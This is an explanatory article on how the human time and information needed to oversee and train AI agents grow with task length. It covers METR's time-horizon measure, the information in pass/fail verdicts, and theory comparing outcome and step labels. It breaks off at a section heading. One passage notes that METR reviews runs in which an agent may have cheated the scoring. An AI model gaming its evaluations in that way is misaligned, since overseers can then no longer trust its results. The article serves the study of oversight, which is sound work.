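# How the cost of human oversight grows with the length of a task

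## What is a task horizon, and what does human oversight cost?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to judge what an AI system has done or is about to do. In training, a person rates an answer or picks the better of two, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards the work that people prefer. People also judge the work of finished systems, as when a programmer reads an AI's code before releasing it. Both take little time when the work is a paragraph or a short function. But AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions in turn with tools such as a browser or a command line, now take on work that would occupy a skilled person for days. Longer work changes how many judgments people have to make, how long each one takes and how far each can be trusted.

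Suppose an agent maintains the software of an online shop. Its smallest job is to fix a discount code that stops working a day early, which takes one changed line. A day-long job is to add a feature that lets a customer send one order to several addresses. A two-week job is to build a new payment system. A reviewer can check the one-line fix by reading it and trying the discount code on its last valid day. The new feature touches perhaps a dozen files, and the reviewer has to think about cases such as a refund on a half-delivered order. Some faults in the payment system will only show up when the first month's accounts fail to balance.

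### Four meanings of "long"

The length of a task can mean the number of decisions in it, the time a skilled person would need for it, the time the agent spends running, or the delay before anyone knows whether the result was good. For the payment system, these might be 2,000 actions, 80 hours of human work, five hours of running time and a month of waiting. The number of successive decisions is called the horizon, written H, and this is the word's only meaning in mathematical results about learning.

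These quantities can diverge widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an empirical study of where errors enter an agent's work, describes one run that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The study also compares two benchmarks. Runs on Vending-Bench exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) although the decisions are simple, while RE-Bench sets time limits of up to eight hours. The number of actions is ambiguous too, because an agent that keeps failing and retrying can take eighty operations to finish a task that needs twenty. The reviewer has to read a long record whether it results from a hard task or a clumsy agent.

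Length also matters less when a task's parts are independent. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier repairs. This dependence also makes a task hard to check, because a reviewer who sees only the latest repair doesn't know about the earlier ones.

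### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of a task's length is how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated that the best systems of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. They also found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

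METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores them. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

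log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

The same curve gives a much shorter horizon for 80% success. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), put it at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, if the results he examined hold for other models. That ratio corresponds to a curve on which the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, so even odds become four to one at a quarter of the length. The ratio is weak evidence about reliability in its own right because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom of the success range separately, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the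 measure's limits.

A task horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so an experienced employee would often need less time.

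METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month pace. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that called for judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

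Estimates for the longest tasks are rough. METR called any figure above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used before the update. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated the human time for those instead of measuring it. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the suite's 228 tasks had no valid human measurement and relied on an expert's value instead. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. When METR (2026) corrected one mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

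Estimates of how fast task horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a horizon measured at 40 hours could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

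Benchmark tasks are also cleaner than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are approximate because Naam converted the METR-style values from an index that combines many benchmarks, but the conversion alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A manager who takes "one work week" to mean that a week of ordinary work needs no checking would be badly wrong.

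### What a judgment records

The time horizon describes what an agent can do. Describing human oversight requires a few more terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A judgment is one human assessment of a step, a part or a whole trajectory, and a label is the recorded result. A reward is a number that scores behavior, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. Since nobody can rate millions of attempts by hand, developers often train a reward model on human labels to predict the label that new work would receive.

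The discount code example shows the main forms of label. The code should work through May 31 but stops working at the end of May 30. In attempt A, the agent (1) reads the complaint, (2) finds the line that compares today's date with the last valid day, (3) deletes the comparison, and (4) writes an accurate note of the change. The code now works on May 31 but never expires. In attempt B, the agent does the same except at step 3, where it changes "before" to "on or before".

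| Form of supervision | What the reviewer judges | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | Attempt A as a whole | Fail |
| Process supervision | Each of the four steps in attempt A | Right, right, wrong, right |
| Trajectory preference | Attempts A and B side by side | B is better |

The single label "fail" does not show which step caused the failure. Finding that step is called credit assignment, and it is easy with four steps and very hard with 2,000. Process supervision locates the mistake directly, but with four steps it requires four judgments instead of one. A trajectory preference requires one judgment, but the reviewer has to look at two attempts, and the label does not show whether the better attempt was good enough to use.

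### The cost in human time

For any of these forms, the human time that oversight takes is a product:

human time = number of judgments × time per judgment × repeats needed for reliability

The number of judgments is the number of separate items that people assess, whether steps, parts, whole trajectories or pairs. Repeats are the average number of people who assess each item. The identity is exact if the time per judgment is the average over all of those assessments.

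Some invented figures for the online shop show how checking time multiplies when the number of steps, the minutes per step and the number of reviewers all rise together. If one reviewer spends a minute on each of the four steps of the discount fix, the check takes four minutes. Suppose the multi-address feature takes 200 steps, each step needs a minute and a half because the reviewer has to recall what came before, and two people read everything. The check then takes ten hours in total, for a feature that a programmer could have built in eight. If the payment system takes 2,000 steps, with two minutes a step and three reviewers, checking it takes 200 hours, against 80 to build it. The shop could instead ask for one verdict on the finished system, but reaching it might take days and the reviewers might still disagree.

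Repeat reviews are the easiest factor to overlook. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, reaching 90% takes about forty reviewers. A moderate loss of accuracy on longer tasks can therefore multiply the cost of review. Panels do even worse when reviewers share a blind spot, because adding more reviewers with the same blind spot does not remove it.

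METR's own testing, for example, keeps the product small by reserving repeated human review for doubtful cases. One evaluation involves around 1,000 runs, which a program scores. Software and manual checks flag runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring, and several people review each flagged run. Most of the other runs get no human verdict.

The product leaves out waiting, which adds calendar time even when nobody is working. METR's runs should in theory finish in about a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to review the results. The delay matters most when work proceeds in rounds. If a developer wants to improve an agent ten times and learns the result of each change a month later, the work takes ten months, even if there is little to read. Running many attempts in parallel yields more labels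 in each round but does not shorten the round. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is slow to confirm, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply.

### Oversight in training and oversight in use

People spend time both providing the labels used to train a policy and checking a single task as it runs. Longer tasks increase the time needed for each, but for different reasons.

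In training, developers pay for labels once and can then use the resulting policy on every later task. The relevant measure is sample complexity, the number of labelled trajectories needed to learn a policy within a stated distance of the best one. Longer tasks can raise it because each label covers more decisions, which makes credit assignment harder. It is also harder to collect trajectories that cover the situations the learned policy will meet, because a long task can lead to a great many of them. A single mistake in training does little damage as long as the labels are right on average, and developers can discard a bad attempt.

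When an agent is in use, each check covers only one task, so the next task needs its own check. The supervisor of the shop's agent has to decide whether to let the payment system go live and find out whether anything irreversible has already happened, but doesn't need to learn which of the 2,000 actions deserve credit. Supervisors therefore use checkpoints, points inside a task at which someone judges the work so far, and decomposition, splitting a task into parts that people can assign and judge separately. In the 98-action run that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes, a person who approved only the account change and the message would have made two judgments instead of 98. This works only if someone knows beforehand which actions matter, and if the person approving them sees enough of the other 96 to notice that the message is going to the wrong recipient.

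## How much does one verdict on a long task teach?

Outcome supervision needs only one judgment per trajectory, but a "pass" or "fail" label carries at most one bit of information, whether the agent took four steps or 2,000. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose a tester at the online shop needs five minutes to decide whether the discount code works and 16 hours to decide whether the payment system does. Testing discount fixes then yields up to 12 bits per hour of review, almost 200 times the rate for payment systems, which yield at most one bit per 16 hours. Finding an error in the longer task also takes more information. If exactly one of its 2,000 steps is wrong and all are equally suspect, identifying that step takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, compared with two bits for the four-step discount fix.

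### Rare successes and unreliable reviewers

Most verdicts carry less than one bit, because anyone who knows the agent's record can partly predict them. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in a correct verdict is the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict provides an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure provides only about 0.01 bits. Showing the learner a correct answer instead provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the success rate, so it provides more information as success becomes rarer.

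| Agent's success rate | Average bits in a pass/fail verdict | Bits in a correct answer, if only one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit. When successes are rare, reliably estimating even one component of the change that training should make takes on the order of 1/p attempts, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, that is about a hundred attempts.

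Longer tasks yield less information per hour of work for two reasons. Each verdict covers more hours, and it carries less information if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent completes half of its eight-hour tasks, so that a verdict on one carries one bit, and assume that its odds of success halve each time the length doubles. On an 80-hour task its odds are one to ten, a success rate of 9%, and a verdict carries 0.44 bits. That is about 1/23 as much information per hour of work as a verdict on an eight-hour task.

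Reviewers' mistakes reduce the information further. When the agent succeeds half the time, a verdict carries 0.28 bits about the true result if the reviewer is right 80% of the time, but only 0.03 bits if the reviewer is right 60% of the time.

### Ord's estimates for 2025

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares the one-bit ceiling with the information available in pre-training, when a language model learns to predict each next token of existing text. He calculates that picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. Context makes the token partly predictable, so for most of pre-training each one offers about 3 bits of new information.

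Reinforcement learning provides far less information per token, because the model has to generate a whole attempt before it gets a reward. Reasoning models in 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem, so a pass/fail reward gave them less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take people an hour or more, the estimate is less than one bit per million tokens. This second figure is rougher because it relies on a guess by Ord. METR had allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and Ord guessed that a million of those were output.

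Those figures date from when o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. Attempts at week-long tasks presumably run to many more tokens, but a verdict on one still provides at most one bit of information. Ord also points out that developers who want a model to be more than 99% reliable have to train it on tasks it nearly always completes, where each verdict again provides little information.

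The ceiling follows from the way that common training methods use a reward. John Schulman gives a short proof in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A policy-gradient method makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average, and less likely if it scored below. Each update is a product

G = S × A

where S is the direction of change that would make the attempt more likely and A, the advantage, is how far the reward was above or below average. The agent generated the attempt itself, so S contains nothing new about what the reviewer wants. All of that information enters through A. The update can carry at most log₂ B bits if A takes one of B values, and none at all if every attempt fails. Schulman adds that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict what it would observe during the task could extract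 more from the same attempt.

When a program gives the verdicts, developers can make up for how little each one teaches by running more attempts. By Schulman's count, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most 5.3 million bits of information. People would need about 880,000 hours, or some 440 working years, to judge that many attempts at ten minutes each, and more than 21,000 working years at eight hours each.

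### How a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has nonetheless produced large gains in reasoning and coding, and Ord warned against reading too much into his own numbers. They are upper limits on what a model could learn from an attempt, and it may learn far less. Bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text used in pre-training is of little use.

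In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and trained only 13 additional ones, totalling 26 bytes. With a pass/fail reward, the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution does not mark which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to store the phrasing along with the method. A reward correlates only with the features that affect success. Pre-training may have included similar problems, in which case the model needed only a small adjustment.

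*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author calls speculative, argues more generally that reinforcement learning can work with a few well-targeted bits of information because pre-training has already supplied the rest. If so, it should succeed when the desired behavior is close to what the model already does, and fail at something like learning a language from scratch.

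In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) report measurements that support this. They planted secret codes in the training data of a small language model and trained it either on the correct answers or by reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. Training on the answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, even for codes that appeared 64 times. The model made 1,536 guesses at each of those codes and got at most ten right, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

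On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do before training, both methods reached about 94% accuracy. The model stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples with reinforcement learning, compared with 193 when it trained on the answers. So the one-bit limit matters most for answers that a model rarely produces. The experiment used one small model and artificial tasks, but a two-week project that an agent almost never finishes is similar to the secret codes, because success is rare in both.

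Ord expects the shortage of information to make models narrower, with deep skill in the tasks that developers train them on and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Looking for the shortage's effects in OpenAI's benchmark results, he estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation on each task. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, objects that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

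### Scores and written comments

A reviewer can convey more than one bit by giving a score. A score on a five-point scale carries up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Scores also distinguish near misses from attempts that were far off, which helps when no attempt passes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. In all three repetitions, the model did better when trained with partial credit for nearly correct answers than with a reward for exact matches only, even when the test counted only exact matches. A program calculated those scores. People's scores are noisier, and if two reviewers often differ by a point on a five-point scale, much of the extra information is lost.

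*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a paper about robots that work alongside people, describes yes/no ratings as quick and easy to give but notes that training then needs more of them.

A written comment can carry far more than a score. Instead of marking attempt A at the discount fix "fail", the reviewer could write that step 3 removed the expiry check and that the agent should have changed "before" to "on or before". Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculated how much such comments can help in a simplified problem. The learner has to find a hidden sequence of L correct steps and has K options at each step. The difficulty of learning, roughly the number of attempts that can still reveal something new, depends on the feedback:

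| Feedback on each attempt | Growth in difficulty | With 4 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | Kᴸ | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | K × L | 40 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

The figures in the last column ignore constant factors. The drop from 10,000 to 40 is large because a random attempt passes only once in 10,000 tries, so a pass/fail verdict carries about 0.0015 bits on average. The position of the first mistake carries about half a bit and lets the learner work out one step at a time. Labels for every step offer a similar advantage. The result assumes that the comments are right on average and that the learner can interpret them. Pass/fail feedback is more useful on real tasks than it appears in the table, because real tasks have many acceptable solutions.

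Experiments have found smaller but still substantial gains. Song and colleagues had a large language model write critiques of a much smaller one's answers. They then trained the smaller model either to predict the critiques or to give, on its first try, the answer it had given after reading one. On a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the smaller model reached 37% accuracy after reinforcement learning with rewards alone and 88% after training to predict critiques. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 53% to 57%. The second method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of the gain may still reflect the critic's greater ability. On most tasks, just letting the model read critiques during ordinary reinforcement learning did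 little to improve its first answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a stronger critic. The model attempts a programming problem, then recalculates the probability of each token in its attempt given the resulting error message. Training shifts the model towards these revised probabilities. The method matched a reward-only method's final accuracy of 41.2% with a quarter of the attempts, and eventually reached 48.8%. The gains were larger for stronger models, which are better at identifying their own mistakes from feedback.

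A comment may also help simply by prompting the model to recheck its answer. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) used problems that models trained by reinforcement learning had failed in all four attempts. Step-by-step critiques led to some correct revisions, but so did feedback that stated only whether the answer was right.

The comments in these experiments came from AI models or programs, so the results don't show how much a person's critique teaches for the time it takes to write. *onPanda* (2026) comes closer, with a tool that lets people correct a model's answer at the point where it goes wrong. It produced 7.4 preference pairs (records of which of two versions is better) per question, compared with six from ranking four answers. Counting pairs overstates the information, though, because four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the six pairs together carry at most 4.6 bits. Human critiques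 are expensive enough that *EnGRICH* (2026) collects them for only a small share of its examples. It uses them to teach a reward model what a good critique covers, and relies on plain preferences for the rest. Bad critiques can also do harm, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models may learn to follow comments even when the comments are wrong.

Comments may be more worthwhile on longer tasks because they add proportionally less to the review time. Adding a two-minute comment to the five-minute check of the discount code increases the review time by 40%. After 16 hours spent testing the payment system, half an hour of writing adds about 3%. But the added time stays this small only if the reviewer has already found the cause of the failure. A reviewer who knows only that the month's accounts do not balance might need longer to find out why than they took to reach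 the verdict.

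## How many whole-task judgments does learning need as tasks lengthen?

Pass/fail verdicts did badly in the hidden-sequence problem because an attempt with three of four steps right got the same "fail" as an attempt with none right. On many tasks, though, partial success has value. Getting 97 of 100 refunds right, for example, is nearly as valuable as getting them all right. Suppose a task's value is the sum of its steps' values, and the reviewer's score reflects that sum. Under some further conditions, the number of judgments that learning needs then grows only polynomially with the horizon H (no faster than a fixed power such as H² or H³), rather than exponentially like the Kᴸ of the hidden-sequence problem.

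### Working out step values from totals

The theory goes back to two papers. One, *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), is motivated by the burden on people who give feedback. Someone asked to score every action of a self-driving car might refuse or take too long, and app users asked to rate every screen might lose patience and give the app lower ratings. In the paper's model, the learner gets a record of what the agent did in each attempt and a single score at the end, which is the sum of the step rewards plus some noise.

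The learner can work out the step rewards by least squares, choosing the step values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted totals and the actual scores.

Suppose the online shop's agent handles a refund request in three steps: it checks the order, calculates the amount and writes to the customer. These steps are worth 3, 1 and 2 points, but the learner isn't given these values. The agent sometimes skips a step and earns no points for it. A reviewer scores four attempts and gives the last one a point too many.

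| Attempt | Checks order | Calculates amount | Writes to customer | True total | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | 7 |

If every score were right, subtraction would be enough. Attempts 3 and 4 differ only in whether the agent checked the order, so that step would be worth 6 − 3 = 3 points. Because of the reviewer's mistake, no set of step values fits all four scores. Least squares looks for the values a, b and c that minimize

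(a + b − 4)² + (a + c − 5)² + (b + c − 3)² + (a + b + c − 7)²

The solution is a = 3.14, b = 1.14 and c = 2.14. The one-point mistake shifts each estimate by only a seventh of a point, and the steps still come out in the right order of importance. For longer tasks, the general formula is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV

where r̂ is the list of estimated step rewards, V is the list of scores, and D has one row per attempt that counts how often the agent took each action in each state. The small number λ keeps the calculation stable when there are few attempts.

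The method needs attempts with different combinations of steps. If the agent always checked the order and calculated the amount together, the scores would show only the two steps' combined value.

Efroni and colleagues measured learning by regret, the total value lost over K attempts compared with the best policy, and proved that it grows with the square root of K. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for a single "good" or "bad" label per attempt. They assumed the chance of "good" rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as the attempt improves. Their regret bound is polynomial in H as long as attempts don't fall on the nearly flat parts of the curve, where almost all attempts get the same label.

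### Coverage of steps and coverage of whole trajectories

A reward model that fits the scores predicts totals well for attempts like those in its data. Training then produces a new policy that behaves differently, so the predictions may fail for its attempts. How badly they can fail depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represents the new policy's attempts.

Step-level coverage is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the old policy does. Trajectory-level coverage is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories. Lower numbers are better for both. Suppose the old policy chooses between two options with equal probability at every step, and the new policy is the best one, which always chooses the first. The step-level ratio is 2 however long the task is, because the new policy is twice as likely to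 take the right action at each step. For a task of H steps, the trajectory-level ratio is 2ᴴ, because the old policy produces the perfect trajectory only once in 2ᴴ attempts on average. That ratio is 8 for three steps, 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step-level coverage is enough for outcome supervision. Outcome supervision had appeared to depend on the trajectory-level ratio because the scores constrain only the sum of the reward model's errors over an attempt, so large errors at different steps could cancel out in the data and then add up under the new policy.

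The proof relies on the Markov property: what happens after a state depends on that state and not on how the agent reached it. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the agent picks among them at random. The reward model overrates one route of each pair by 2 points and underrates the other by 2. These errors would cancel in every total if an overrated route in always led to an underrated route out, and vice versa. But the choice of route out doesn't depend on the route in, so all four combinations occur equally often. In half of them the predicted total is wrong by 4 points, so a least-squares fit would rule out this model. Errors can go undetected only if all the routes into the state have roughly the same error and all the routes out have the opposite one. Those errors also cancel under the new policy, however it combines the routes.

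The argument works for states that the old policy visits often. Step-level coverage ensures that the other states, which are rare in the data, can't be very common under the new policy. Applying this at every step, Jia and colleagues showed that changing the policy can increase the average squared error in predicted totals by at most a factor of order H³C, where C is the step-level ratio.

Developers could therefore convert outcome labels into step labels. They would fit a reward model to the scores of half their trajectories, use it to assign step rewards to the other half, and then run any algorithm that expects step rewards on that second half. If no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total, the conversion adds an error of order √(H³C/n) with n trajectories, so getting the error below ε takes on the order of H³C/ε² trajectories. Jia and colleagues concluded that if process supervision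 does much better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in outcome labels.

### What replacing H labels with one costs

That result left open which power of H is unavoidable. In June 2026, Ren and Xie settled the question for learning from stored trajectories in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* In their setting, each step earns between 0 and 1, so a whole attempt can earn up to H. Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. It judges each candidate policy by a pessimistic estimate that still fits the data, which keeps it from favoring policies that look good only because the data contain little information about them.

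Ren and Xie also proved that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² bound in the worst case. An earlier result shows that learning from step labels needs at least order H³/ε² trajectories in the worst case. So in the worst case, one label per trajectory requires at most about H times as many trajectories as a label for every step.

Their lower bound uses a simple problem in which an agent chooses between two actions at each of H steps, and its choice has no effect on what comes next. One action earns (1 + Δ)/2 on average and the other (1 − Δ)/2. The stored attempts come from random choices, so the step-level ratio is 2. Each attempt gets a label of H or 0, and the probability of H is the attempt's total reward divided by H. The label is in effect a pass/fail verdict, and better attempts are more likely to pass.

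In a task of H steps, replacing one bad action with a good one raises the chance of a pass by only Δ/H. With 100 steps and Δ = 0.1, the chance might rise from 50% to 50.1%. Detecting a difference of size x between two probabilities near 50% takes about 1/x² observations, so the learner needs about H²/Δ² trajectories, or roughly a million for 100 steps and 10,000 for ten. A policy that gets a fixed share of the actions wrong loses an amount proportional to HΔ. To stay within ε of the best policy, the learner must therefore detect a Δ of about ε/H, which takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

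With step labels, the learner could compare the two actions at each step directly, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² trajectories, or about a hundred in the example, however many steps the task has. Step labels therefore save a factor of H² on this problem, not H. The bound of order H³/ε² for step labels must come from harder problems, so the single factor of H comes from comparing two different worst cases.

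The H⁴ rate also depends on how noisy the labels are. A label of 0 or H typically differs from the true total by about H/2. If the reviewer made small independent errors at each step, the error in the total would grow only as √H, and the calculation would give H³/ε². If the totals were exact, about H attempts would be enough, because the learner could solve H equations for H unknowns. Human errors probably grow in proportion to the total. For example, a reviewer who overrates projects by 10% is wrong by ten times as many points on a project worth ten times as much. This makes the H⁴ rate more relevant to human scores than the artificial 0-or-H label suggests.

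Reviewers could also score parts of an attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each attempt into equal segments and gave each segment one score. They found that the number of segments has little effect on learning when each score is a sum of rewards with independent noise at every step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this to problems with too many states to list, where d numbers describe each state and action. When the learner knows how its actions change the state, the best achievable regret is of order d√(HK), whatever the number of segments. With yes/no labels, however, learning from long segments can take exponentially more data than learning from short ones.

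Both papers assume that the same reward rule applies at every step, which is why a single total can be so informative. If an agent does the same kind of step 100 times in one attempt, the total divided by 100 is as precise as the average of 100 separate scores. An agent that processes a hundred similar refunds comes close to this. In the payment system, most steps differ, so the number of things to learn grows with the task. If d grows in proportion to H, the bound of Liu and colleagues implies on the order of H³/ε² trajectories, the same as for the two-action problem with independent noise at each step.

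*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, instead counts the labelled examples needed to train a verifier, a model that checks chains of reasoning. For a chain of n steps, using outcome labels increases the number of examples needed by a factor of order n/ln n. This factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, so it grows slightly more slowly than the length. The result applies only to chains that satisfy a condition the thesis calls non-redundancy.

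### Preferences between two trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give either one a score. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a reviewer prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−γ(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the true totals and γ is how sharply the reviewer distinguishes them. At γ = 0 the choice is random, and at a high γ the reviewer nearly always picks the better attempt.

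Ren and Xie adapted their algorithm to preferences by replacing least squares with logistic regression, which fits probabilities instead of totals. The leading term in the number of trajectory pairs it needs is still of order H⁴C/ε². If the learner underestimates every attempt by 10 points, preferences cannot reveal the error, but the error does not change which policy is best.

However, the bound also includes constants that depend on γH. When two attempts differ greatly in value, the reviewer almost always picks the better one, so the choice provides little information about how much better it was. With γ = 0.1, going from 10 steps to 100 worsens one of these constants by a factor of about 4,300, on top of the growth from H⁴. Jia and colleagues' corresponding bound grows exponentially with the range of possible totals, which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model and not to their proof.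 The number of judgments needed to learn from preferences is therefore polynomial in H only if longer tasks don't produce more lopsided comparisons. Developers could make comparisons less lopsided by pairing attempts of similar quality, though the theorems assume random pairs.

### Agents that collect their own data

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that outcome labels can also be enough when the agent makes new attempts as it learns. If an attempt can earn at most 1 in total, their algorithm needs on the order of H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by the coverability. Coverability is the best step-level ratio that any way of collecting data could achieve against all the policies under consideration. The bound is about H times larger than for a comparable algorithm with step rewards. The bound for preferences has the same form, apart from constants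 that depend on how sharply the reviewer distinguishes attempts.

In each round, the algorithm picks the policy that looks best under an optimistic interpretation of the scores so far. It then makes H attempts. In the first, it follows the new policy for one step before switching to a fixed reference policy. In the second, it switches after two steps, and so on. Switching at different points helps separate the value of early and later steps, but accounts for one of the three factors of H.

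Chen and colleagues also showed that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because a wrong reward model can keep the agent away from the attempts that would correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by re-estimating rewards and policy values together in every round. For some problems the bound doesn't cover, they found that learning from outcome labels takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step labels.

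### Putting the results on one scale

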